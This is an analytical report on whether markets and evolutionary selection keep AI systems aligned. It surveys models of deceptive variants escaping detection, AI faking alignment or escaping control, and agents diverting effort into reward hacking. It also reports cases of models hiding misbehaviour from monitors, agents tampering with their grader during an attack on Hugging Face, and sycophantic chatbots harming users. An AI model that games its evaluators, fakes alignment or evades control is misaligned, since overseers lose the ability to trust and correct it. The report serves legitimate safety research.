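| Variation | Random copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Possibly copying errors, possibly deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small steps | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Direction | Nobody plans the outcome | People foresee some effects and choose accordingly |

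Godfrey-Smith's other dimensions include whether specialised cells do the reproducing, as eggs and sperm do in animals, and how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich care most about direction, especially who chooses the survivors. A breeder can produce a gentle breed from purely random mutations by deciding which puppies to keep.

Boudry and Friederich define a domesticated population as one whose reproduction people control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI so far counts as domesticated, because people decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models. AI would "go feral" if systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Like Hendrycks, they fear what many generations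 of such competition would produce, but they disagree with him that a market is already such a competition.

An intelligent AI might notice that people were selecting for docility and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a motive to pretend is already selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could produce the selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers failed to notice and select against it. This reply works against Hendrycks, but buyers are still at risk, because training could produce a deceptive system in a single generation, without evolution, and a buyer who judges by appearances would buy it. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a catastrophe is possible but exclude it from their argument.

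They also suggest that AIs beyond human control might not evolve blindly, since a superintelligent system could plan its own successors. Hendrycks's mechanism would then fail, but this would offer people little reassurance, because the AI would choose those successors by its own criteria.

For people who expect markets to favour well-behaved AI, aviation is the best evidence that a competitive industry can become safer. Passengers care greatly about safety, so airlines compete on their safety records and lose business after disasters. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, despite early predictions that competition would erode its safety standards.

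Aviation and nuclear power became safe in different ways. Airline passengers are usually the people who die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose an airline carefully. A household buying electricity rarely knows which reactor it came from, and regulators did much more to make reactors safe. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think nuclear rules are now strict enough to hold the industry back. If they are right, nuclear safety is expensive and has survived because the law required it, which supports regulation more than markets. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, but AI has countless uses and even its designers understand it poorly.

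### Can the breeders keep control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, draw almost the same distinction with their breeder and ecosystem scenarios. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, they report that in an ecosystem even very simple self-copying programs reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception. In Tierra, for example, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, parasites evolved, followed by parasites that live off other parasites, though nobody had set out to produce either.

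The three researchers think that AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write an altered version, tests that version, and keeps it if it does something useful. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replied that people wrote the tests. An agent has descendants if it is good at fixing bugs and solving programming exercises, so he considers the process to be breeding.

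A deeper objection is that AI developers select for intelligence, which may well help a system to deceive people and escape. Farmers selected cows for milk, and a cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a creature also need not be cleverer than its victims to harm them, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

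Boudry answers that chess computers have surpassed every human player and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess is a weak comparison because a chess program can only choose moves, while companies want AI agents to write code, use other computers and carry out long tasks unsupervised. All of these skills would help a system copy itself. Boudry may be right that skill doesn't create the desire to escape, but it makes the consequences worse if something else does.

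The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which thousands of people can alter. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because a developer may select for docility while a later user selects for addictiveness or skill at hacking. Boudry replies that dogs also had thousands of separate breeders, whose different tastes produced very different animals. He concludes that AI is unlikely to converge on selfishness. This is a reasonable conclusion about AI in general, but such varied selection will also produce some dangerous systems, and people can learn little about the most dangerous lineage from how AI behaves on average.

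In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that breeders can judge an AI only by its behaviour, but adds that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. Breeders also made mistakes, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A farmer could throw these potatoes away, whereas a popular AI model may be running in millions of copies before its rare failures appear.

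These disputes stem from a disagreement about who bears the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues argue that when some experts predict the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst prediction. Boudry thinks this kind of caution often does more harm than good. He blames it for holding back nuclear power, and so causing deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and for blocking Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency.

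Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that partial control could make matters worse, as antibiotics do when they kill the weaker bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees about the mechanism and thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and which has never caused a true catastrophe. He says people will need docile AIs to hunt down the feral ones. Safety research is therefore still needed to work out how to make an AI that stays docile while it fights other AIs.

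### Competition among biased advisers

Researchers have since built the kind of formal models Cowen wanted. One addresses whether a customer needs any well-behaved AI, or whether several biased ones are enough if they have to compete.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a user who must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world. AI systems from several providers have relevant information, and each provider has its own preferences about what she does. The user's interests must lie close to some weighted average of the providers' interests. If *u*(*a*, *y*) is the value to her of action *a* when the state of the world is *y*, and *U*₁ to *Uₙ* are the values to the *n* providers, then for every *a* and *y*:

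|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*a*, *y*) + *d* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

The weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to at most 1, *d* is any constant, and *ε* is the largest remaining gap between the average and the user's interests. Mathematicians call the range of possible averages a convex hull.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each adviser values a drug by its benefit to the patient, plus two points if its own company makes it. The average of the two advisers' values then includes one extra point for each drug, which doesn't affect the choice between them. Setting *d* to −1 removes that point, so the gap is zero even though neither adviser is trustworthy by itself.

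Collina and colleagues prove three results about equilibria, where no provider could gain by changing only its own system. When the gap is zero, competing biased advisers lead the user to her best action if a perfectly aligned adviser could. If she reports her beliefs plainly and sometimes chooses imperfectly, she still does nearly as well, as long as an aligned adviser could have told her roughly how good each action was. If she tries all the systems and then uses only the best one, she does nearly as well without any further assumption about how the information is distributed.

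To see why the last result holds, suppose the user is getting much less than an aligned adviser would give her. Any provider could then win her business by offering what the aligned adviser would offer. Her interests are close to a weighted average of the providers' interests, so a large gain for her must raise that average, and at least one provider would therefore gain from making the offer. That provider will make it, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. If the weights in that average add up to 1, her loss is at most 2*ε*.

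The doctor's case also shows how the condition fails. Suppose that some patients need physiotherapy, which neither company sells. The average of the two advisers now overrates both drugs by one point compared with physiotherapy. The best choice of *d* leaves a gap of half a point, so a patient could lose up to one point of benefit, compared with two points if a single company had the market to itself. Now suppose that each adviser adds two points for any prescription, whichever company makes the drug. Every possible average then has the same bias, and adding a hundred more such advisers would not reduce it. Competition cancels biases only when they point in different directions, and the providers all share a bias if every company earns more when people spend longer talking to its chatbot.

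The model makes other generous assumptions. It assumes that all the advisers have the same information, so any of them could make the winning offer. In a real market, the company with the most biased system may also have the most capable one. It also assumes that the user either knows how every system will respond or can accurately measure how well each would serve her. Her measurements would be wrong if a system behaved better during the trial than afterwards.

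Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times to represent imperfect AIs, and compared the judgments each version produced on 1,000 scenarios with those of the original. The best weighted mixture came substantially closer to the original than any single version did. This was an easy case, because rewording scatters errors around the target, whereas commercial incentives would push them all in the same direction. The results on opinion polls are more persuasive because the targets were real people's answers. Mixtures of language models' answers again came closer than any individual model across a wide range of questions.

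### Agents that divert effort

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies what happens after a firm has bought its AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), each firm hands its computing capacity to an AI agent, which may divert some of it to a task the owner never authorised. A coding agent might spend effort on passing tests without producing the software the tests were meant to check, which is reward hacking. If the agent has capacity *A* and diverts an amount *b*, it chooses *b* to maximise

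*J* = *m*(*X*) · Π(*A* − *b*; *p*, *w*) + *f*(*b*)

Here Π is the firm's profit from the remaining useful work, given the price *p* of its product and the wage *w*. The agent's reward from diversion, such as a higher test score, is *f*(*b*), and each extra unit of diversion adds less reward than the last. *X* is total diversion across the economy. As *X* rises, so does the chance of a shared disaster that destroys part of everyone's output, and *m*(*X*) is the fraction of profits that firms can expect to keep. With a 10 percent chance of losing half of all output, *m* is 0.95.

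Pinter sets *f*(*b*) = *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀), in which *ψ* and *b*₀ are positive constants. An agent that diverts some but not all of its capacity then stops where

*m*(*X*) · Π*ₐ* = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the reward gained.

Prices restrain the agents because workers and AI are more productive together. If AI agents everywhere do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so diverting it forgoes more profit. In Pinter's model, if a 1 percent increase in useful AI work raises output by half a percent, then halving that work across the economy makes each remaining unit about 41 percent more valuable to its firm. This protects owners partly at the expense of their workers, who earn less.

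Shared risk has the opposite effect. A disaster would reduce a firm's profits but not the agent's test scores, so an agent that expects a disaster has less reason to do useful work. In the same example, an expected loss of 29 percent of profits would cancel the 41 percent increase. When risk rises steeply enough with diversion, the economy can have two equilibria. In the good one, agents divert little, disaster is unlikely and useful work is worth doing. In the bad one, agents divert a lot because they expect others to.

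Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values to see which case is more likely. At their central values there is only one equilibrium, with relatively little diversion, and shared risk adds little to that diversion. Under more pessimistic values the losses could be far larger. This is mildly reassuring at best, because it rests on AI models' estimates of how AI agents behave, and nobody has yet measured how much weight an agent gives to its test scores compared with its owner's profits.

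Price discipline also works only if the agent is already partly aligned. The wage mechanism affects the agent only because its objective includes the firm's profit. Without that term, its objective would be just *f*(*b*), and it would divert everything it has, whatever happens to wages. Pinter keeps these objectives fixed, whereas Ely and Szentes let selection change them. His result is therefore about how markets restrain a given set of agents, and it leaves open which agents will spread.

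Firms in the model spend too little on caution because each ignores the risk it creates for the others. Pinter's example of such harm is the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He finds that requiring every firm to spend more on checking its agents does not always help, because more useful work raises wages and weakens the discipline that prices provide. Moving money from extra AI capacity into checking can help if all firms do it together.

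### Pleasing the customer

Buyers choose what pleases them, even when it is bad for them or someone else. For this reason, Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, warns about sycophantic AI in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He describes training as a faster version of selection. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the answers they liked. A chatbot has therefore already been selected for pleasing people before customers start choosing. Heylighen cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions until those people became psychotic or killed themselves. A user in that state may feel that only the chatbot understands them, and keep paying for it.

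Boudry answers that people are still to blame. If a company breeds an AI to be addictive, he argues, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, not from blind evolution, just as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right about the cause. But cigarettes were under full human control and sold extremely well, so the comparison gives little reason to trust selection by customers.

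The result on competing advisers does not remove this difficulty, because it assumes that the user recognises what is good for her. If she prefers the flatterer in every trial, competition will produce advisers that are better at flattery. Selection works well when a customer eventually discovers her mistakes and can tell which product caused them. A business whose AI accountant hides a loss will probably find out when the money runs out, but somebody whose chatbot praises a bad novel may never learn why publishers rejected it.

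People who never chose the AI have even less protection. Heylighen imagines an AI trying to help a user keep his job by searching for incriminating information he can use to blackmail his boss. The AI is serving its customer, perhaps very well. To prevent this, Heylighen relies on guardrails (training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests) and on the morality that models absorb from human writing. Most published texts condemn murder and theft, so a system that predicts how a text will continue should rarely recommend either.

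The same mechanism can produce bad behaviour in a different setting. To explain why models sometimes seem deceptive, Boudry cites the AI researcher Séb Krier's observation that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. A model that follows the pattern of its text will behave only as well as the situation suggests it should, so a user who wants help with blackmail can describe a situation that suggests the model should help.

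The user in Heylighen's example, who wants to blackmail his boss, has no reason to pay for guardrails, and a competitor's AI that didn't refuse would serve him better. Sellers may still find guardrails profitable, because most customers will never want to blackmail anybody and some will avoid a company with a reputation for helping criminals. Where guardrails aren't profitable, the boss needs protection from outside the market. A law that made the seller pay for the boss's losses would give it a reason to keep the guardrails even if no customer wanted them.

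## The case that alignment lasts only while it is visible and rewarded

If a company keeps costly guardrails to avoid lawsuits or win cautious customers, it has a reason to keep them only while somebody can tell whether they work. Some economists similarly think that markets can sustain alignment in general, but only while people can see and reward it, and that small lapses in visibility or reward may be enough to lose it over many generations.

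Their test is whether a population of well-behaved systems is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small number of differing variants cannot take it over. This is stricter than winning today's customers, because a product can lead its market for years and still fail if a slightly less well-behaved version would gain on it.

### Machines that make machines

In 2023 Cowen asked on his blog for a formal model of Hendrycks's argument, and that October the blog published the abstract of one by Ely and Szentes. Their model uses the economy described earlier, in which software splits each machine's output between new machines and goods for people. The machines have no preferences and never compete with people.

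Suppose a machine makes three units a year and then wears out, and a new machine takes one unit to build. The efficient software puts one unit into a replacement and two into goods. Firms own the machines, buy electricity to run them and compete until nobody makes a profit, so a year's electricity costs two units, the same as the goods sell for. A copying error then produces a variant that puts 1.01 units into copies and 1.99 into goods, and every copy inherits the error.

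If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can pay one unit for an efficient machine and nothing for a variant. The variant's owner then earns 1.99 units from goods and nothing from copies, but owes two units for electricity. Running the machine loses money, so the owner cuts its power and the line dies out.

This outcome needs the right prices as well as transparency. If buyers pay one unit for any machine, the variant's owner takes in 1.01 + 1.99 = 3 units and spends three, one on the machine and two on electricity. That owner breaks even like everyone else and has no reason to switch the machine off, so the variant spreads even though buyers can see what it does. Transparency helps only if buyers then pay less for the variant. Ely and Szentes prove only that some prices protect the efficient machines.

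### Why small deviations escape

Real buyers can't read an AI system so well. Ely and Szentes therefore suppose that buyers see a reading of how many copies a machine has made, with some error:

*S* = *h* + *X*

Here *h* is the true number of copies and *X* is a random error between −*a* and *a*. If *a* is 0.1, efficient machines give readings from 0.9 to 1.1. The variant that makes 1.01 copies gives readings from 0.91 to 1.11. Only a reading above 1.1 proves that something is wrong, and that takes an error of more than 0.09, close to the largest possible.

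How often this happens depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error changes smoothly with its size, and so falls to zero at the largest possible error. If, for illustration, it falls in a straight line from a peak at zero error, an error above 0.09 occurs in one case in 200. Even if buyers destroyed every copy from a machine with an impossible reading, the variant would leave about 1.005 surviving copies (1.01 × 0.995) for every one that an efficient machine leaves.

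The general calculation follows the same steps. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no larger than *x*, and *g*(*x*) its density, which measures how common errors of about that size are. The variant's surviving copies number at least

*h* · *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

and a small increase in *h* changes this number at the rate

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* · *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from giving more impossible readings. At *h* = 1, the first term is 1 because no error exceeds *a*, and the second is 0 because the density is zero there. So a variant that promotes itself only slightly more than the efficient machine always gains, however small *a* is.

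| Copies the variant makes | Chance of an impossible reading (*a* = 0.1) | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | just under 1 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

In this example, doubling the deviation doubles the extra copies but quadruples the chance of discovery, so the market detects only large deviations.

Ely and Szentes also prove that, with any imperfection of this kind, only one equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. In it, machines make only more machines, so people consume nothing. There are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, so no variant can make more than one copy of itself.

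### What the result depends on

The theorem sets no limit on how long a variant takes to spread. If nobody ever caught the variant that makes 1.01 copies, it would go from one machine in a thousand to half of them in about 694 generations. That is nearly seven centuries at one generation a year, but under two years at one a day. The chance of discovery in the table doubles the wait to about 1,400 generations. If readings became ten times as precise, the fastest-growing variant would make about 1.0001 copies, and the wait would rise to about 138,000 generations. Ely and Szentes are right that greater precision never fully closes the gap, but people might reasonably accept a delay a hundred times as long.

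Buyers in this economy also ignore any evidence short of proof. They expect every machine to be efficient, so they pay full price even after a reading of 1.09. If errors follow a bell curve, they have no maximum size, so no reading is proof and buyers never pay less. A buyer who thought one machine in a thousand might be a variant would offer slightly less for those with suspicious readings.

The distribution of the errors also matters. If all errors up to 0.1 in either direction were equally likely, the variant that makes 1.01 copies would be caught 5 percent of the time. If buyers destroyed what they caught, it would leave about 0.96 surviving copies and die out.

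*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion by treating the chance of detection as fixed. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to people, misaligned ones keep everything, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. Aligned variants survive as long as the expected penalty for misalignment is at least the share they give up. If they give up 10 percent, detecting half of the misaligned variants and taking a quarter of the resources of each one detected is enough. But a variant that leaves people nothing should be easy to recognise. The variants that trouble Ely and Szentes are more like one that leaves people 9.9 percent instead of 10, which would probably escape detection.

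The most important assumption is probably that each machine copies its own software, errors included, into every machine it builds. People in this scenario can't edit the software and decide only how much electricity each machine gets. In practice, a software company can install every copy from one stored original. If firms reinstalled the original every 500 generations, the variant in the table would multiply about twelvefold and then disappear. Small errors accumulate without limit only when each generation builds the next, which becomes more likely as AI systems take over the design of their successors.

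The model's final state is harder to believe than its early stages. People end up consuming nothing, yet they still supply all their electricity for free, because Ely and Szentes hold the supply constant. Real owners of power stations would presumably find another use for them long before that. The slow loss of the efficient state doesn't depend on assuming a constant supply.

### Alignment as insurance

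Besides prices, Lo and Zhao consider help after a disaster as a reward for alignment. Copies of a model share parameters, data centres and suppliers, so one failure can disable all of them at once, and somebody then has to repair and restart them. If people do this mainly for systems that have served the public, alignment works like insurance, because a lineage bears the burden of alignment in normal times and gets help after a failure.

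In a simplified case, an aligned system leaves 1.5 successors in a normal year, and a self-directed system, which spends everything on its own growth, leaves 2. A shared failure happens in one year out of ten on average. People then restore the aligned systems, which leave 1 successor each, while self-directed systems leave 0.05. A lineage can also be partly aligned, with some of its systems aligned and others self-directed.

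| Aligned share of the lineage | Successors per system, normal year | Successors per system, failure year | Long-run growth (average logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.324 |
| 35% | 1.82 | 0.38 | 0.445 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.365 |

Self-directed systems leave the most successors on a simple average over the years, about 1.8 against 1.45 for aligned ones. But growth compounds, and one failure cuts a fully self-directed lineage to a twentieth of its size, from which it needs more than four years of doubling to recover. Measured by the average logarithm, which accounts for such losses, the lineage that is 35 percent aligned grows by about 56 percent a year in the long run, the fully aligned one by 44 percent and the fully self-directed one by 38 percent.

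Lo and Zhao work out the best mixture in general. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation and *c* the alignment cost. People help an aligned system with probability *s*, which measures how accurately they target their help, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Then *r* = 2*s* − 1 is 0 if they help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. In normal times, people may also reward the systems they favour, with *B* the reward as a fraction of normal growth. After a failure, human help is worth *h*_H successors and a system's own repairs are worth *h*_A.

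If people help at random, selection favours no alignment at all, however much good the aligned systems do. If *rB* ≥ *c*, it favours complete alignment, because the extra reward covers the cost even when nothing fails. In between, the fastest-growing aligned share is

*f* = *p*(1 + (1 − *s*)*B*) / (*c* − *rB*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) / *r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A / *h*_H) / *r*

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises with the chance of failure and falls with the cost of alignment. The second subtracts for help that reaches self-directed systems by mistake, and the third for what systems can repair by themselves. In the simplified case the terms come to 0.40, 0 and 0.05, which gives the 35 percent.

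The condition *rB* ≥ *c* describes a market in which customers pay extra for good behaviour. How accurately they recognise that behaviour matters as much as how much extra they pay. If alignment reduces a system's growth by 25 percent and customers judge correctly 90 percent of the time, *r* is 0.8 and the reward has to be about 31 percent of normal growth. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, *r* is 0.2 and the reward has to be 125 percent, because so much of it goes to systems that aren't aligned.

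Insurance without such rewards also depends on people recognising aligned systems accurately. The simplified case assumed they never made mistakes. If they were right 90 percent of the time, the highest aligned share would fall from 35 to 23 percent. It would be zero at any accuracy below about 79 percent, even if people still did much better than chance.

It is also unclear who would target the help. A company whose data centre fails will restart its own products, probably in order of revenue. Lo and Zhao's aligned systems provide public services, and their owner gets little of the benefit. Unless somebody with wider interests controls the restart, help may go to aligned and self-directed systems almost equally.

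### Losing the reward

Human help is worth less as insurance to a lineage that can repair itself. In the simplified case, selection stops favouring alignment once a lineage's own repairs are 44 percent as valuable as human help, even if people judge perfectly. The limit is lower when failures are rarer. Lo and Zhao put it at about 20 percent when the chance of failure is 2 percent and the alignment cost is 10 percent.

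A lineage can also make itself independent of human help by putting resources into backup systems instead of public service. Selection then favours whichever protects the lineage with fewer resources, so once backups do, the aligned share drops straight to zero. Growth in the number of systems can have the same effect with no change in technology, because if people can restart only a limited number, each system can expect less help as the population grows.

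People may also stop evaluating AI systems carefully. Evaluation takes effort, and everyone benefits from the better behaviour it encourages, so each person would rather leave the work to others. In Lo and Zhao's model, careful judges dwindle unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and are numerous enough to begin with. The model describes selection over human generations, which is slow, but a busy customer deciding whether to read a safety report faces the same temptation today.

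Even when selection favours some alignment, it may not favour enough for humans to survive. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao let a larger human population restore AI systems more effectively after failures, which made alignment more valuable to those systems. They ran 1,000 random sequences of failures from the same starting point. Within ten human generations, alignment reached the level needed for human survival in 52 percent of them. Early failures helped people by slowing the growth of the AI population. In a run with one failure in the first human generation instead of five, the AI population grew too fast, alignment fell to zero and the human population declined towards zero.

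Punishment might substitute for reward. Lo and Zhao let people restrict the growth of any system they judge to be self-directed. They also add one kind of system that gives up some growth to look aligned and another that gives up some to escape human control. Suppose alignment reduces growth by 10 percent, faking it by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent, and people misjudge one system in ten. The table shows each kind's growth relative to that of a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

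| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Faking | Escaping | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Aligned |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Faking |

Self-direction is still an advantage if the penalty is light. As the penalty gets heavier, it also does more harm to the aligned systems that are penalised by mistake, until faking works better than honesty. In this example, aligned systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Lo and Zhao cite a real case from 2025, in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and kept misbehaving.

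Even if control works, its effects may not last. Suppose that people stop controlling AI and stop rewarding good behaviour, and that aligned systems then spread 5 percent less per generation than self-directed ones. After 50 generations, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems would be about 8 percent of what it was.

### Agents that police one another

Other AI systems might reward alignment if people no longer can. In *Interactive Alignment*, Princeton economist Chassang (2026) studies an economy in which humans set the agents' initial principles and then have no control. The agents are AI farmers who grow either barley or hops and need a partner with the other crop to make beer. Each farmer sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in acquiring more farms, so generosity slows its growth. But farmers can read each other's constitutions, the written principles that guide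 their decisions, before agreeing to trade, so generous farmers can refuse selfish partners.

Refusing selfish partners is not enough. Suppose all farmers share with humans and shun anyone who doesn't. A farmer who shares but trades with everybody loses nothing, and gains whenever a selfish partner turns up. Such farmers can spread, which gives selfish farmers someone to trade with. A further rule against trading with farmers who fail to shun has the same problem, because nobody is punished for ignoring the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite series of these rules breaks down, starting with the last one.

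A rule that refers to itself does better. Farmers who follow it share with humans and trade only with others who share and follow the same rule. A rare farmer who drops any part of the rule finds almost no one to trade with. If farmers give away half their beer, selfish newcomers die out as long as they make up less than a third of the population.

This protection works against a single small invasion but can fail if mutations keep coming. Sooner or later, chance mutations push selfish farmers past one third, while enforcers who have lost the majority need more than two thirds to win it back. With ten farms, half of the beer going to humans and very rare mutations, Chassang's formula implies that enforcers are in charge about 0.2% of the time. They are in charge even less often in larger populations.

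Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, which shares and shuns only while its own kind is in a large majority and otherwise behaves like a selfish farmer. It therefore gives up no growth when outnumbered, and it resumes sharing when its kind regains its large majority. Chassang proves that, under suitable conditions and with very rare mutations, a population of pragmatic and selfish farmers consists entirely of pragmatic farmers at least half the time.

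Chassang also tested these ideas with 100 farms run by one of OpenAI's language models, in ten runs of 100 rounds for each starting constitution. In each round, the agents chose seeds, met a random partner, read the partner's constitution, and decided whether to trade and how much beer to send to humans. Forty farms then changed hands. Farms that had invested more were more likely to win them, and each farm that changed hands took on the winner's constitution. Finally, each farm revised its constitution, which could hold at most ten principles and was its only memory. For each farm, there was also a one-in-four chance per round that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch.

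All four constitutions told farmers to send at least half their beer to humans, though pragmatic enforcers could send 30 percent when their partner made no such commitment. Enforcers refused to trade with partners who would not commit to sending humans 40 percent. Norm enforcers added a rule much like the self-referring one. Pragmatic enforcers relaxed their trading rules whenever the average share sent to humans in the previous round was below 40 percent.

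| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Total sent to humans | Total produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the last 20 rounds, the average share sent to humans had fallen to about 6 percent across the altruist, enforcer and norm enforcer runs. Norm enforcers maintained their share better than ordinary enforcers, but they turned down so many trades that humans received hardly any more beer from them. Pragmatic enforcers sent humans about a quarter more beer than either group. Their share also declined, but it stayed above the shares of the other two groups throughout.

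The farmers rarely became openly selfish. Their commitments to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or gave way to notes about which seeds yielded most. This decline, which resembles what happens to a company's founding principles, had two causes. Farms that kept more beer spread faster, and repeated rewriting weakened the promises whether or not this helped a farm grow. All four versions included both causes, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed. Chassang also set the rates of turnover and rewriting high to save money, so the number of rounds is a poor guide to how long the decline would take in real agents.

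When selfish agents are common, and human need is presumably greatest, a pragmatic enforcer in the theory gives nothing to the people it should protect. But Chassang argues that an agent that keeps giving under those conditions will disappear and be unable to help anyone later.

### Human judges and automatic tests

This report has so far treated misjudgements by people and agents as random, but some AI systems may be good at causing them. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026), a neuroscientist at University College London, considers systems that design their own successors while humans decide which designs get computing power. Harris supposes that a system's score is its real usefulness plus its skill at deceiving evaluators, and that the two evolve independently. Each system also has some minimum chance of leaving a locked copy, which only reproduces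 itself, so the population can't lose what it has gained. If scores have an upper limit, the population approaches the highest reachable score. For example, if usefulness is worth up to 10 points and deception up to 3, the highest score is 13, which requires the maximum of both. Harris therefore suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on well-defined tasks, so that deceiving people does not help a system get it. Harris accepts that this would not end reward hacking.

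Lo and Zhao describe the 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the activity of the roughly 1,200 agents involved went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Replacing a human judge with an automatic one changed the target of deception from a person to the grading system. Objective criteria also reward only what somebody has managed to define, and working code is easier to define than concern about third parties.

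Research on transparency could help both kinds of judge. In the penalty example, if people misjudged one system in 20 instead of one in ten, aligned systems would outgrow the fakes at any penalty, and would outgrow all the others at any penalty above about 11 percent. Raising the cost of faking from 15 to 20 percent would also remove the upper limit on the penalty. Lowering the cost of alignment likewise widens the gap between the two costs. But if faking costs less than being aligned, no penalty makes aligned systems grow fastest.

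Ely and Szentes's result suggests giving priority to a penalty that doesn't shrink along with the deviation. Such a penalty would stop the small variants, whereas more precise readings only slow them down. Suppose inspectors examined one machine in 50, read its software perfectly and destroyed the copies of any variant they found. The variant that makes 1.01 copies would then leave at most 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, and would die out even if the routine readings never caught it. Larger variants could spread despite such rare inspections, but the routine readings catch those. On this reasoning, a method that establishes exactly what a few systems do is worth more than one that gives a rough impression of them all. It may also be much harder to develop, since it requires reading some machines perfectly, and Ely and Szentes regard perfect transparency as an unrealistic ideal.

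In Chassang's economy, agents can punish selfishness only because they can read each other's principles. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution in considerable detail, but that checking whether it governs each important decision is harder. A company might have to reveal trade secrets to prove that it does. Agents could instead judge one another by their observed choices, which would reveal fewer secrets, but their readings would again be noisy and small deviations would go unpunished.

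## The case that good values can compete on equal terms

Chassang's pragmatic enforcers keep their beer while selfish farmers outnumber them, and share it once their own kind is back in the majority. Some philosophers and AI researchers think almost any agent could do something similar. An agent that cares about art, friendship or paperclips could spend nothing on them while competition lasts, grow as fast as its rivals, and pursue them afterwards. Competition would then not weed out values, even those that take many resources to pursue.

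The idea answers a worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He considered a future in which minds can copy themselves and compete for resources. Some would spend part of their income on things that make life worthwhile, such as humour, art and love, while others would spend everything on growth. Bostrom feared that those who spent everything on growth would crowd out the rest, much as aligned systems can eventually end up in the minority if alignment puts them at a small competitive disadvantage. He thought people could prevent this only by taking control of their own evolution, which would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

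### Growing first and spending later

Bostrom's lovers of art and humour lose because they use resources on what they value while they are still competing. In a thought experiment from 2012, two civilisations can put that off. They begin colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time, using probes that build more probes at every star they reach. One civilisation wants only to spread. The other wants to fill the universe with happy lives, so its probes carry an extra instruction to start creating those lives once there is nowhere left to colonise.

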